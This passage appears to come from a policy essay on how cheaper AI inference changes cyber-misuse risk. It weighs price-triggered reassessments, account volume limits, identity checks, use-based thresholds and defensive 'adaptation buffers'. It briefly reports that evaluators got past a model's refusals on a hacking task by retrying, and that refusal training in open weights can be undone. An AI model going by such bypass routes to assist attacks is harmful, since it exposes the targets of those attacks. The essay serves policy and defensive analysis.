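California's SB 53 could accommodate such reports. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Cost figures would suit that purpose. Testers could also produce them for open-weight models, which they can download and run, but publishing the figures doesn't stop anyone from using a model on their own hardware.

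### Reassessing models after price and speed changes

A stronger rule would require a new risk assessment whenever the cost of using an ability has fallen by a set factor, such as ten, since the last one. Assessments would then be due about every 11 months if prices fell thirteenfold a year, or every 17 months if they fell fivefold. A similar rule could apply when a provider launches a much faster service, such as OpenAI's Ultrafast mode.

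The trigger should use the cost per completed task. For the 50-step agent job in the second section, that cost fell much further than Anthropic's advertised prices, so a trigger based on those prices would have missed most of the change.

The developer wouldn't always have to repeat every test, since a result measured with a fixed number of tokens still holds after a price cut. It would need to recalculate how many people could afford those tokens, and test with a larger token budget if attackers could now pay for more. For a fast mode, it would need to check whether an attack could now finish before defenders respond.

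Anthropic's 2024 safety policy is a precedent for reassessing a model that hasn't changed. It called for a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of getting better results from a model. A price trigger would similarly require a new assessment once the price of using a model had fallen far enough.

The main objection to a rule about each company's own price cuts is that a developer controls only its own prices. If a rival releases an equally capable model at a tenth of the price, the risk grows even though the first developer did nothing. The rule could also hurt every customer by discouraging price cuts. A yearly review based on the lowest price on the market would avoid both problems and would be at most a few months late.

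California already reviews its legal definitions yearly, but the criteria mostly concern how easy the definitions are to apply. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's technology department should consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments until June 1, 2026. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, which could give regulators another chance to include cost.

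Cost fits the existing criteria poorly because a company can't know next year's market price when it starts training a model. It would work better as a reason for reassessment than as part of the definition of a frontier model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a related argument for clear limits, though it agrees that the state could improve its definition of a frontier model.

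The developer of an open-weight model could also reassess it after release, but could do little about a bad result, because it can't withdraw the model or add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, it is more useful to consider future prices before release, when an assessor could ask what would happen if the model became ten or a hundred times cheaper to run.

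### Customer checks and volume limits

Companies that run models for others could verify the identity of heavy users and limit how much new accounts can do. Such limits act directly on the number of attempts in the harm identity. To get around a limit, an attacker has to open more accounts, and each one may need a new false identity and payment card. The attack stops being profitable when:

attempts allowed per account < cost of a new account ÷ profit per attempt

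Limits on use per account have to get tighter as AI gets cheaper. The smart-contract scan in the fifth section made about 8 cents per contract. If a usable false account costs $20, a limit of 250 contracts per account would roughly wipe out that profit. After a thirteenfold fall in the price of AI, the same scan would earn about $1.20 per contract, and the limit would have to be 16 contracts to do the same.

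For personalized phishing, which earned an estimated $1.58 per email, the limit would be 12 emails. No company that uses AI to answer its customers could operate under that limit. Volume limits can therefore be more effective against long, expensive searches that earn little profit than against crimes that are already very profitable.

Identity checks can be more selective. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals. If each check costs $5 and the checks stop half of the criminals checked, checking every customer costs $100,000 per criminal stopped. If the provider checks only the heaviest 1% of users, and 40 of the criminals are among them, it spends $50,000 to stop 20, or $2,500 each. The other 60 criminals go unchecked, but they use less AI than the 40 who are checked.

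Checks also reduce privacy, and criminals can evade them through the illegal resellers that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described. Effective checks may push criminals towards open-weight models. Puri suggests that models that run offline became more attractive to attackers when OpenAI shut down accounts it had linked to cyberattacks.

Companies can still check some users of open-weight models, because the largest models need expensive hardware that most people rent. A provider that hosts GLM-5.3 could block suspicious work, although none did in Epoch AI's Firefox test. A company that only rents out chips could verify its customers' identities, but it usually can't see what they use the chips for. Neither check is possible when a criminal runs a model on their own hardware.

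*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points to this problem in assessing the EU's rules, since open weights let more people automate and scale up attacks. AISI adds that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

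### Triggers based on use

A law could base its threshold on the number of tokens a model produces, agents it runs or people who use it, instead of on training compute. A model would then come under the law once it was used widely enough, however little its training cost. The EU's criteria already include the number of users, but they leave the Commission to decide which models qualify.

Tokens would often be a better measure than revenue. A revenue threshold would hardly have detected the shift to DeepSeek among Vercel's customers in May, because the tokens were so cheap.

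Large providers already count tokens to bill for them, so reporting the counts would cost little. A law could begin with light duties, such as watching for failures that affect many agents at once, and add more as use grew. This approach suits the risk of accidents well, because the number of rare errors grows with use.

A threshold based on usage is less suited to addressing misuse. Most models that are heavily used do mostly harmless work, and a few skilled attackers can do great damage with a model that hardly anyone else uses. Companies could also divide their customers among several nearly identical models to keep each below the threshold, unless the law counted them together. For open-weight models, regulators could add up use at large hosting companies, but they would miss copies on private machines.

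### Using the delay to strengthen defenses

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that keeping dangerous abilities from spreading becomes harder as their cost falls. She proposes using what she calls "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. Governments and companies would use this time to prepare for attackers who have it.

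For example, when a closed model can first build a certain kind of exploit, its developer would tell the government and give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The government could then set a date four months away by which the owners of important systems should be ready. AISI also describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

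Of the five proposals, only this one protects against models on private hardware, because it changes the target and doesn't require identifying the attacker. A hospital that has fixed a flaw is safe from attacks on that flaw by any model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom and their three closest intelligence partners issued a joint call to prepare. Uren infers that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

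The buffer may be too short. Four to seven months is plenty of time to update a browser, but not always enough to fix medical devices that have to wait for planned maintenance. Preparing also takes money and staff that small organizations lack, so governments would probably have to pay for some of the work.

Defenders also lose time if the developer keeps a new ability secret. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model, and a developer could similarly use a strong hacking model internally for months before outsiders learned of it. SB 53 helps because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from internal use. Laws aimed at frontier models are therefore most useful for helping defenders know when to start preparing.

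### What restrictions would cost

The same price cuts that help attackers also let small companies buy good security reviews and let schools and clinics use tools they couldn't afford before. AISI, which warns about the risks of open-weight models, also lists their benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular job and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work.

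A general limit on cheap AI would give up many of these benefits for a small reduction in crime, because ordinary users far outnumber criminals and often need more computing. It would do especially little to reduce phishing, because AI has long been a tiny part of its cost. Restrictions are easier to justify for a few expensive and dangerous uses, such as long searches for software flaws by customers who haven't verified their identity. Those restrictions would work only until an open-weight model offered the same ability, which might take only a few months.

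The case for delaying the release of open weights is stronger than the case for delaying a price cut, which a provider can reverse. If misuse of a cheaper hosted model rises sharply, its developer can raise the price, limit new accounts or block certain requests within a day. A delay of several months, rather than the two weeks Z.ai took with GLM-5.3, would give defenders more time, but it would also keep the model from many people who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.
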